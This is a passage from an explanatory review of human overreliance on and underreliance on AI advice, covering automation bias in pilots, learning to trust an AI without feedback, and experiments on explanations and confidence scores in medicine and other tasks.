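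The experiments do not show that physicians defer to AI in particular, because no group got the same labels from a human source. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same behavior in members of the public, in a version that did not explicitly attribute the classification to an AI. People may hold on to almost any label they see before the evidence. Practicing physicians also know far more about a patient than one label, so they have more chances to notice that something is wrong.

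### Pilots and the origin of automation bias

Research on this kind of deference began in aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied how people use automated aids in simulated flight, and described two errors that make up automation bias. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not report it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong directive from the aid without checking it against other evidence, or despite contradictory evidence.

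Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a flight simulation in which a warning system falsely told professional pilots that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all of them shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running.

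The pilots may not have noticed the contradiction. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots who described their decisions after such flights often "remembered" signs they had expected but that had not been there. A professional may therefore sincerely report that she checked an output when she did not.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press the right button for each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong directive for another six. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

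The students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events that it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3 percent of the same events. The students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong directives, even though the gauges or the map contradicted them.

They did all this while thinking too little of the aid. On average they estimated that 82 percent of its directives were right, when the true figure was 94 percent. Their trust was therefore too low and their overreliance was high at the same time. (They still got more of the 100 events right than the students without an aid, 89 against 84, so the aid did more good than harm.)

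Students in this experiment who thought the aid had given more wrong directives tended to follow fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44, which suggests that skepticism helps. However, catching errors may have caused the skepticism, since a student who caught several wrong directives would naturally give a higher estimate. Skitka's written summary also contradicts the table of correlations by describing the students who found the aid most reliable as the least likely to err.

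In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried several ways of getting people to check. Neither error became measurably less common when students worked with a second crew member, saw the word "Verify" next to each directive, or were told they must check every directive. Students who learned about the two errors and how to prevent them followed 2.6 of the 6 wrong directives on average, compared with 3.8 for students with ordinary training. But this training did not reduce omission errors. To avoid those, students had to keep watching the instruments when the aid reported nothing.

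Mosier and colleagues also tried making professional pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. They may simply have been more careful people.

### How one person can make both errors

People who underrate an AI can still adopt its mistakes. This is partly because checking takes time, and people with firm opinions about an AI, whether good or bad, expect to gain little from it.

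Suppose a lawyer is right 60 percent of the time on her own and could, with some effort, find out for certain whether an AI's answer is right. If the AI's answer is wrong, she has to work out her own. The table shows how likely she thinks she is to end up right, depending on her opinion of the AI.

| Her estimate of the AI's accuracy | Without checking | After checking | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
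| 95% | 95% (accepts the answer) | 98% | 3 points |
| 60% | 60% (either choice) | 84% | 24 points |
| 10% | 60% (decides alone) | 64% | 4 points |

A lawyer who deeply distrusts an AI has almost as little reason to check its output as one who deeply trusts it. If her distrust is mistaken, she will have trouble finding out, because she never checks. The breast radiologists at Urbanside, who dismissed most of their tool's marks at a glance, may have been in this position.

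Habitually dismissing AI answers can also let errors through. Suppose the lawyer rejects every answer that surprises her. Of the AI's 100 answers, 30 surprise her, but these are wrong no more often than the others. She rejects 24 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and accepts the other 14 wrong ones because they didn't surprise her. She has therefore rejected 30 percent of the right answers (her underreliance rate) and accepted 70 percent of the wrong ones (her overreliance rate). She may feel vigilant because she rejects so many answers, even though she hasn't examined any of them. She is especially likely to miss mistakes that come with a persuasive explanation.

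How much attention people can spare also matters. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Skitka's students had to keep steering, so checking the gauges took attention away from the joystick. A professional might therefore examine an AI's output carefully on a quiet morning but accept a similar one unread on a busy afternoon, even if her opinion of the AI hasn't changed.

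People may also leave the work to the machine. Students in Skitka's study who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more of both kinds of error. The correlation was 0.66 for commission errors, stronger than for any other attitude she measured. Psychologists have long observed that people put in less effort when they share a task with others, and Aviation Today reports that Skitka's team thought the same might happen when the partner is a computer.

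Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found both tendencies in one online fact-checking experiment. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, but they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A person who puts in less effort has weaker evidence of her own and is less likely to notice when a confident AI is wrong. If she remains just as sure of her own judgment, she will also reject some correct predictions.

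### Does doubt lead to checking?

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish skepticism from verification and reliance. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking. A person can doubt an answer without checking it, check it and miss the error, or reject it without finding anything wrong.

Blanchard and colleagues' review concerns what they call organization-backed AI advisors, such as a company's service chatbot or an employer's internal knowledge tool. These systems may seem more trustworthy because an organization stands behind them. The reviewers found few studies of such advisors in real use, so they relied on experiments in similar settings. Only two of the 18 studies they compared examine skepticism itself.

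People who become skeptical may still accept an error. In another study from the review, Spearing and others (2025) tried to discredit AI as a source before people read AI-generated false claims. The participants became more skeptical of AI in general, but the false claims influenced them about as much as before. Liu and others (2026) recorded how 77 people worked with a chatbot whose answers included plausible falsehoods inserted by the researchers. Among those who relied on it too heavily, a typical pattern was to hesitate over a false statement and then accept it.

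Attitudes seem to influence whether people check AI answers at all. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 online participants answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right about three of them. They could also search the web or consult other AI systems, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on opinions they already held, such as their trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some participants checked regardless of the question, and others never saw a need to.

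These constant checkers resemble the second of the three users, but they check answers indiscriminately instead of rejecting them indiscriminately. Checking takes effort and does not always work. Consulting another AI predicted more accurate answers, but visiting ordinary websites did not. The choice of questions probably explains part of this. Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which sources conflict, and had the chatbot give the wrong answer that was most common in search results. For example, it claimed that Venezuela has the most plant diversity in South America after Brazil, when the right answer was Colombia. A participant who doubted this claim could easily find a page that repeated the mistake. A web search is likely to be more useful on most questions.

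Surveys of workers give mixed results. In a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee and others (cited by Blanchard and colleagues), those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own skills reported more. Software practitioners surveyed by de Souza Santos and colleagues said they verified what chatbots told them. But Cawley (2026) reports in *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* that barely any workers verify the information AI gives them. Occupation may explain some of the difference, since engineers can test code by running it, while most office workers have no equally quick test.

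If one survey asks about trust and another about checking, the share of workers who distrust AI and the share who rarely check it must add up to more than 100 percent to show that some workers do both. If 70 percent distrusted AI and 60 percent rarely checked it, at least 30 percent would have to do both. If the figures were 40 and 50 percent, everyone who distrusted AI might have checked it. To count the workers who distrust AI but don't check it, researchers have to ask the same workers about both. Recording the checking, as Yazan and colleagues did, would be better still, because the pilots' false memories suggest that even honest professionals can be wrong about what they checked.

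## Can people learn how far to trust an AI they cannot check?

A professional who can't check an AI's output when she has to decide might still learn from experience how often the AI is right. But she has to find out later which outputs were right, and her own decisions can prevent that. If a doctor dismisses an AI's warning of cancer and orders no biopsy, she may never learn whether the patient had cancer. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) uses a mathematical model to work out how this affects her trust in the AI.

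### A doctor who learns only from biopsies

In the model, a doctor and an AI each judge a long series of patients. The AI is either better or worse than the doctor. She doesn't know which, so she holds a belief, the probability that it is better. With each patient she goes through the same steps:

1. She combines her own verdict, the AI's verdict and her belief about the AI into a probability of cancer.
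2. She orders a biopsy if that probability reaches a fixed threshold.
3. If she orders one, she learns the truth and uses Bayes' rule to update her belief about the AI.
4. If she doesn't, she learns nothing and her belief stays the same.

De Véricourt and Gurkan call this "verification bias". It is the selective labels problem again, now as an obstacle to the professional's own learning.

Suppose that 10 percent of patients have cancer and that the doctor orders a biopsy when the probability of cancer is at least 12 percent. She is right about 80 percent of the patients with cancer and 80 percent of those without it. A better AI would be right about 90 percent of each group, and a worse one about 70 percent. She has no bias against machines, so she starts with a 50 percent belief that the AI is the better one. One correct verdict from the AI raises that belief to 56 percent, whereas one error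 lowers it to 25 percent, because the worse AI makes errors three times as often.

Now suppose the AI is the better one, and it flags a patient who looks healthy to her. Given her belief about the AI, she puts the probability of cancer at 10 percent and orders no biopsy. If she had known how good the AI was, she would have put it at 20 percent and ordered one. In every 1,000 patients, the AI flags 90 who look healthy to her, and 18 of them have cancer. As long as she dismisses these warnings, she can't learn anything about the AI from them.

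Her belief determines who gets a biopsy, and therefore how accurate the AI appears to her:

| Her belief that the AI is better | Who gets a biopsy | Biopsies per 1,000 patients | AI right among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 65% | Patients the AI flags | 180 | 50% |
| 33% to 65% | Patients both flag | 90 | 80% |
| Below 33% | Patients she flags | 260 | 90% |

The AI is right about 90 percent of all patients throughout. When she trusts it, she sees 90 false alarms among its 180 flags and never learns that it correctly cleared 810 healthy patients. Her trust rises over time only if the AI is right in more than about 81 percent of the biopsies she sees. It is right in only half of them, so her trust falls. Once she distrusts the AI, she follows her own verdicts and finds that it had correctly cleared 162 of the 180 healthy patients she sent for a biopsy, so her trust recovers before falling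 again.

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the AI is better than the doctor and the condition is rare enough (below about 33 percent of patients in this example), her belief that the AI is better goes up and down forever. If the AI is worse and the condition is common, she may become permanently convinced that it is better, because most patients are ill and so most of its alarms turn out to be right.

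In this model, a doctor who weighs the evidence she sees evenly never permanently rejects a better AI. She can reject it permanently only if she gives its errors extra weight, as many people do with algorithms. In the example, counting each error as slightly more than two errors is enough.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The result depends most on the doctor ignoring patients who had no biopsy. Those patients also provide information, because the better AI would flag 18 percent of all patients and the worse one 34 percent. If the doctor knew how common cancer was, she could tell the two AIs apart by counting the flagged patients. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who fully used such information would eventually learn the truth. Few doctors would do this in their heads, but a hospital statistician could do it for them.

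The doctor in the model also knows her own accuracy and the two accuracies the AI might have, and none of these ever change. She never orders a biopsy just to test the AI, and missed cancers never come to light. In reality, some patients return with a tumor, and doctors may not use the same AI indefinitely because a software update can replace it. The model shows that a fair-minded person can fail to learn how far to trust the AI, but not how often real doctors do.

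In Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, Gurkan says that people lack opportunities to learn from a machine unless they continually consider its advice. They can consider the advice without following it. In the model, a doctor who always follows her own judgment, but compares the AI's verdict with each biopsy result, is certain to learn eventually whether the AI is better.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

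People who never see outcomes seem to judge an AI by whether its answers match their own. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked online workers to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. The workers made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own.

In the first experiment, 301 workers began with 20 cases that people in a pilot study had felt confident about. At least 80 percent of the pilot group had given the same answer in each case, but this majority answer was wrong in six. Each worker got one of three models at random. Each model was right in 14 of the 20 cases, but one agreed with the majority answer in all 20, another in 14 and the third in 8. The workers received no feedback. They then did ten cases that people tended to feel unsure about,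 for which all three models made identical predictions.

The more a model had agreed with workers, the more they relied on it, whether its predictions were right or wrong. When their first answer differed from the model's, those who had seen the most agreement switched more often than those who had seen the least, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought their model was more accurate and more competent.

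Yet the model they relied on most could not have corrected a typical worker, because it made the same six mistakes as the majority. The model they relied on least disagreed with the majority on all six of those answers, but also on six that the majority got right.

Even a perfect AI agrees with a person only as often as that person is right. If a doctor is right in 80 percent of the cases she feels sure about, a perfect AI will contradict her in the other 20 percent, and she will probably count each contradiction as the AI's mistake. An AI that makes the same mistakes she does will never contradict her in these cases. Judging an AI by how often it agrees with them therefore misleads people most when the AI is right and they are confidently wrong, which is where it could help them most. This method works better for people whose confident judgments are nearly always right, as long as the AI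 is about as accurate on the cases they find hard.

In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 workers after the first 20 cases that their model had been right in either 50 or 80 percent of those cases. Workers told the higher figure then relied more on the model, and how often it had agreed with them earlier no longer had a measurable effect on their reliance overall.

A third experiment, again without feedback, varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model on cases they felt sure about reduced their reliance on it only if they also felt sure about the cases where they agreed. The researchers excluded some participants from this analysis to make the groups comparable, which left 308 of 402. Lu and Yin worry that people who lack confidence in a subject may not be concerned enough when an AI contradicts something they do know. All three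 experiments used laypeople, and a radiologist's confident judgments are probably more reliable than a layperson's guesses about dating.

### Trust over repeated use

Chatbots' persuasiveness adds to the problem. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which participants received advice on five two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability. In the first, 123 students discussed each question with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

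In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it argued against every student's own answer. Students adopted its answer 95 percent of the time if it had always been right, 80 percent if it had been right half the time, and 61 percent if it had always been wrong. Four rounds of feedback changed how much students relied on the assistant, but most still followed it even when it had been wrong every time. They were easy to sway because they had felt particularly unsure about the fifth question.

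Later experiments removed the feedback or used a final question that participants felt confident about. Overall, people with feedback followed a consistently helpful assistant 67 percent of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21 percent. Without feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent, and the assistant's record made no reliable difference. Kovach and colleagues' participants, who judged ages from photographs without feedback, also showed no overall learning.

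Feedback taught the students something about the assistant's general reliability but did not teach them to recognize its false claims. In the fifth conversation of the first experiment, the assistant persuaded them 82 percent of the time when it was wrong and 76 percent when it was right, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy on that question was 51 percent before the conversation and 47 percent after it. Most AI systems are not instructed to mislead, however, so their errors may be less persuasive.

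Even with feedback, people often report no change in their trust. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed data from 240 people who each worked through 30 cases with AI help. The cases involved grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each case, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3 percent of cases, the estimate did not change.

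To judge whether people changed their estimates enough, the researchers used a Bayesian benchmark:

Expected accuracy = (S × starting estimate + AI successes) ÷ (S + AI successes + AI failures)

S is how many past cases the starting estimate counts as. If someone starts at 70 percent and S is 10, one success should raise the estimate to 73 percent and one failure should lower it to 64 percent. On average, people moved their estimates about half as far as the benchmark prescribed, but when they moved them at all, they moved them about 95 percent as far. An unchanged estimate is not always a failure to learn, because a person who rounds to the nearest ten would still report 70 after a rise to 73. Biswas and colleagues caution that they cannot separate rounding from real inertia in their data.

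People can come to agree with an AI more, and rely on it more, as they gain experience with it. Kyootai Lee, Wooje Cho, Han-Gyun Woo and Simon de Jong describe six studies of corporate credit rating in *The Confidence Equation*, published in the Journal of Management Studies. Over 30 rounds in three sessions, participants estimated a company's rating, saw an AI's advice and decided whether to adjust their estimate. They also received feedback on their own accuracy and the AI's. Their first estimates gradually moved closer to the AI's, they relied on it more, and their average accuracy rose from session to session, but their final answers still leaned toward their first estimates. Studies with full-time employees gave broadly similar results.

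In some rounds, participants also saw the company's rating from the previous year. They were much more likely to follow the AI when its advice was close to that rating, and relied on their own judgment when the two conflicted. This is another form of judging by agreement. If the AI has already used last year's rating, participants risk counting it twice, the same risk the Danish physicians faced with the dipstick.

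Rising accuracy does not prove that participants became better at judging the AI, since people also improve at rating companies with practice.

There is less evidence from workplaces. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a field study by Kahr and others in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time even though they recognized its flaws. Their trust could have grown through learning or merely through habit.

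### Feedback that researchers have tested

Showing people the correct answer after every case is the way of teaching them how far to trust an AI that has the most direct support, from Jones and colleagues' experiments. Professionals seldom get these answers in their daily work, but practice on old cases can provide them. An audit firm could have an auditor estimate the losses on 20 old loan portfolios, then show her the model's estimates and the actual losses. Jones and colleagues' first experiment resembles such training because it gave participants four practice questions before the one that counted.

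A short practice session gives only a rough idea of a tool's accuracy. In a session of 20 cases, a tool that is right 70 percent of the time has about an 11 percent chance of getting at least 17 right, and one that is right 90 percent of the time has about a 13 percent chance of getting fewer than 17 right. If the tool was trained on the same past loans used in the session, it will also look more accurate than it is.

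People practising with an AI should see some of its mistakes. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites research by Bahner and others (2008) in which people who had seen an automated aid make mistakes checked its advice more. The theory also predicts that an assistant that is always right may teach people less about judging for themselves than one they know can be wrong.

### Proposals for learning from real cases

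Delayed outcomes could help if the firm records the AI's estimate and the auditor's at the time of the decision. Lee and coauthors recommend a dashboard that compares an employee's predictions and the AI's with what happened. A logistics coordinator could learn from it that she should override the AI in bad weather. But Jones and colleagues point out that delayed results are hard to learn from, and that a business decision can fail for many reasons besides bad advice. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025), which proposes an indicator of when to trust an AI's opinion, assumes immediate and accurate feedback and suggests substitute signals for when outcomes come late.

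Auditing a random sample of overridden cases would address de Véricourt and Gurkan's problem more directly. Suppose the hospital in the example tested 30 of the lone warnings the doctor had dismissed. It would find about six cancers if the AI was the better one and about two if it was the worse one. The sample has to be random, or doctors will test only the warnings that already worried them.

The hospital would have to test a sample of the patients the AI cleared, as well as those whose warnings the doctor dismissed. If it tested only dismissed warnings, her trust would still fall when she follows the AI, because she would not see when its all-clears were correct. If the hospital tested one in ten cleared patients, each result would have to count ten times, or the biopsies she chose herself would still dominate her impression.

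The support for such audits is mathematical. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who sees the outcome of every case will learn which kind of AI she has, and a properly weighted random sample of cases approximates seeing them all. A hospital could hardly biopsy apparently healthy people for an audit, so it would need a safer check, such as a follow-up scan or a later look at cancer records.

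## Do explanations, confidence scores and warnings improve reliance?

Feedback on past cases arrives slowly, if at all, so developers also try to help people while they are deciding. They may show an explanation, a confidence score or a warning next to the AI's answer, or make users think for themselves before seeing it.

An explanation, confidence score or warning may help people tell right outputs from wrong ones, so that they accept more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. Or it may only make them accept more outputs of both kinds, or fewer of both. A rough test is to subtract the share of wrong outputs they accept from the share of right outputs they accept. If auditors accept 70 percent of a model's right estimates and 50 percent of its wrong ones, the gap is 20 points. If an explanation raises these shares to 80 and 60 percent, the gap is still 20 points, so the auditors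 are no better at spotting errors. Their decisions could still improve if the model is right often enough.

### Explanations that persuade either way

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 257 Chinese medical students chose drugs for patients in short written cases. Each student worked through 15 cases with five possible drugs, for a total of 3,855 decisions. They first divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct, then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could redistribute the points. About half of the students also saw the model's reasoning. The recommendation was right in 73 percent of cases.

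Accuracy in this study means the percentage that a student put on the correct drug. When the AI was right, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points, from 87.4 to 93.7 percent. When the AI was wrong, they lowered it by 4.9 points, from 14.3 to 9.4 percent. Because the AI was usually right, explanations added 3.3 points overall. If both effects stayed the same, explanations would raise average accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 44 percent of the time.

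The gain came from students following the AI more closely. Explanations increased the average change in the recommended drug's probability by 2.3 points when the AI was right and by 7.7 points when it was wrong. There is no sign that explanations made students better at telling good advice from bad. Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations made them worse at it, but that may go too far, because students had probably already chosen the recommended drug in many of the cases where the AI was right, so their answers had less room to change.

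The likely reason is that a language model can argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one. Readers who take fluency as a sign of accuracy will give both answers more weight.

Explanations did the most harm when students started with the right answer and the AI contradicted them with a wrong one. In those cases, 35.7 percent ended on the correct drug without an explanation and 21.3 percent with one. When students started out wrong and the AI was right, explanations helped almost as much, raising the share from 74.6 to 88.4 percent. Skilled students who were unsure of themselves did 12.4 points worse with explanations when the AI was wrong. Across all cases, they did only 0.7 points worse on average, which could easily be due to chance.

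Even without explanations, these students changed their estimates as if the AI were more accurate than it was. The radiologists who read the Stanford X-rays gave their AI too little weight, so an aid that only raised reliance might have helped them more.

### Skin lesions, laypeople and physicians

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether expertise protects people from a persuasive explanation. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the figures here come from the preprint.

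In one experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. All participants saw its answer and a confidence score. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows how the AI's help changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

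| What came with the answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Aids that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Compared with a confidence score alone, a written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. By these figures, an explanation would help on balance if the AI were right more than about 58 percent of the time. The AI in the experiment was right 83 percent of the time, so the group with written explanations improved most overall, by 7.7 points, though the overall differences between aids were not statistically significant.

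The written explanations rarely described features that were not in the image. More often, they applied a real diagnostic criterion to an ambiguous feature. One explanation for a wrong melanoma diagnosis was that the two halves of the mole did not match, which was plausible because the mole was abnormal, though harmless.

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each image without a list of options. Their first choice was right 11.5 percent of the time without AI and about 33 percent with it. They improved most when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score, and least with written explanations, though this difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy.

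Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience. Zewe quotes Xu's view, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. But the physicians were right 11.5 percent of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen much even if they had copied every wrong diagnosis. They also seem to have passed up a lot of good advice, since the AI was right about 79 percent of the time. The correct diagnosis was among their three choices about 60 percent of the time, so many physicians apparently listed the AI's diagnosis without putting it first.

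A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task provides some support for the idea that expertise helps, because more of the students were "deferential". But Xu and colleagues count people as deferential if they misjudged every image that the AI got wrong, which would include a student who ignored the AI but did not recognize the disease. The same problem affects their finding that deferential laypeople were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for the others). People who know less are more likely to misjudge both images that the AI got wrong, whether or not they defer to it.

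Written explanations did have one benefit for the physicians, whose confidence corresponded more closely to their accuracy than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.08). A physician who knows which of her diagnoses are likely to be wrong can refer those patients to a specialist. For laypeople, written explanations weakened this correspondence when the AI was wrong.

### When an explanation makes an answer checkable

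Fok and Weld's 2023 theory predicts most of these results. They argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer.

The highlighted route in their maze example does this. A person accepts the answer when the route works and solves the maze herself when it doesn't, so

Accuracy together = AI's accuracy + (1 − AI's accuracy) × her own accuracy

Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. A person who is right 80 percent of the time alone could reach 82 percent by using the AI, if she can always tell when its answer is right. If she can't check its answers, she would do best to ignore them.

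Their contrasting example is an AI that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One reviewer praises the special effects and the theme, then complains about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. The AI classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The explanation looks sound because the highlighted passages do appear in the review and are positive. The reader can discover the error only by reading the whole review, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

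Medical explanations, like the one for the film review, often point to evidence without showing that the conclusion is right. An irregular border is evidence for melanoma, for example, but does not confirm the diagnosis. The explanation may also leave out the alternatives. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the question is which one is closest. Highlighting the route to one exit does not answer it, because a person would need to see the shortest route to each of the three. Similarly, a good argument for one drug does not show that another would be worse.

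Explanations can also mislead people when the AI is right, because users may reject a correct answer if they notice that the AI reached it for a bad reason.

Fok and Weld tested their theory against 29 results from earlier studies, checking whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did as well with just the AI's answer and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves when they already knew the results. Whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a judgment, and they could easily have judged more generously where the explanation had worked.

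### The cost of checking

An explanation that permits a check is useful only if people make it. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice that depends on costs and benefits. In simplified form, a person checks if

Chance that the AI is wrong × value of correcting the error > cost of checking

Suppose the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time and a correct answer earns the user one dollar. Checking is then worth 20 cents. She accepts the answer unchecked if checking means solving the maze from scratch and that feels like 50 cents' worth of effort, but she checks if tracing a highlighted route feels like only 5 cents' worth. An explanation that takes as much effort to use as the task itself should make no difference, which could explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit.

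Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes that had four possible exits and ranged from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50. The AI was right 80 percent of the time. It explained its answer with either a highlighted route or written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which are much harder to follow. In line with the theory, participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made checking easier. This result contradicts the common view that explanations always increase overreliance.

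Mazes are an unusually favorable case, though. When the simulated AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, which anyone could recognize as a mistake. One version even marked the crossing with a change of color, but a real system that could detect its own errors that precisely could probably avoid them.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no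 explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues think the AI's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognize its errors. The evidence for this is weak, because radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the AI's wrong diagnosis 30 percent of the time, about as often as those who saw little or no explanation (25 to 31 percent). They did agree with its correct diagnoses more often. Some of the improvement came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it did not. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness. But it had no significant effect in the cases where the AI was right under all three formats or wrong under all three.

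The list of five diagnoses did worse when the AI was wrong. Radiologists who saw an incorrect diagnosis at the top of the list gave that diagnosis 63 to 80 percent of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses. But the AI made different mistakes in each format, and those in the list may have been harder to spot.

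### Confidence scores

A confidence score is much quicker to use than an explanation. The score helps if the AI is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which is different from being calibrated. Suppose two AIs each get 70 of 100 questions right. One shows 70 percent confidence every time. The other shows 90 percent for 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40 percent for the other 40, of which 16 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second is more confident, on average, when it is right.

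A lawyer who is right 60 percent of the time on her own does best with the first AI by accepting every answer, which gets her 70 right. With the other, she can accept the 60 confident answers, of which 54 are right, and work out the remaining 40 herself, getting 24 right, for a total of 78. She would do the same if the scores were somewhat inflated, at 95 and 50 percent. But if they were 95 and 65 percent, she would accept every answer, because 65 is higher than her own 60, and get only 70 right.

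Even if the lawyer uses good confidence scores well, she accepts six wrong answers. Fok and Weld distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which counts each of those six as a mistake, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the AI was more likely than she was to be right, given what she knew. They prefer the strategy-graded kind because it does not blame people for errors they could not have foreseen.

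Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, studied what happens when an AI's confidence scores are too high or too low. Participants guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right 70 percent of the time throughout, but its average confidence was 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group. The first experiment had 126 participants, who got no help in judging the scores.

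Only about a quarter of the people who used a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem. People took the underconfident AI's advice 40 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the calibrated AI and 70 percent for the overconfident one. The calibrated AI improved their accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, the underconfident AI by 6.5 and the overconfident AI by 7.2.

In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants also learned during practice whether each answer was right, and saw the AI's overall results. About three-quarters now recognized the miscalibration. People with the overconfident AI accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

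Participants made their clearest mistake with the underconfident AI. Learning that it was better than its scores suggested should have raised their trust in its answers, but they rated their trust in its predictions at 4.4 on average, compared with 5.0 among people in the first experiment who had not been told. Seeing the AI make errors does not explain this, because participants with a calibrated AI saw just as many and trusted it about as much as before. Participants with the underconfident AI seem to have treated a fault in its scores as a fault in its answers. If the scores were corrected before being displayed, users would not have to adjust for the fault themselves.

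Khanna and colleagues also tested numbers, in combination with explanations. Half of their students saw a single recommendation, and half saw the AI's top two drugs with percentages, such as 70 and 30. When the AI was wrong, explanations cost 3.1 points of accuracy with a single recommendation and 6.6 points with percentages. The researchers conclude that percentages made the harm worse. But the two losses differ by only about one standard error, so the difference could be due to chance. Students with percentages were also more accurate when the AI was wrong, with or without an explanation:

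| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Percentages for two drugs | 18.2% | 11.6% |

This may be partly because the AI's second choice was sometimes the correct drug. When the AI was right, students who saw percentages were 3 to 4 points less accurate than those who saw a single recommendation. Percentages therefore mostly made students more cautious, and explanations removed some of that caution.

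GPT-4o's confidence would have been little help in finding its errors. The model was right 74.4 percent of the time in the 52 percent of cases that met the researchers' threshold for high confidence, compared with 73.4 percent overall. The internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues measured separated right from wrong answers much better, so the usefulness of a confidence score depends on where it comes from.

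### Disclaimers, highlights and indirect answers

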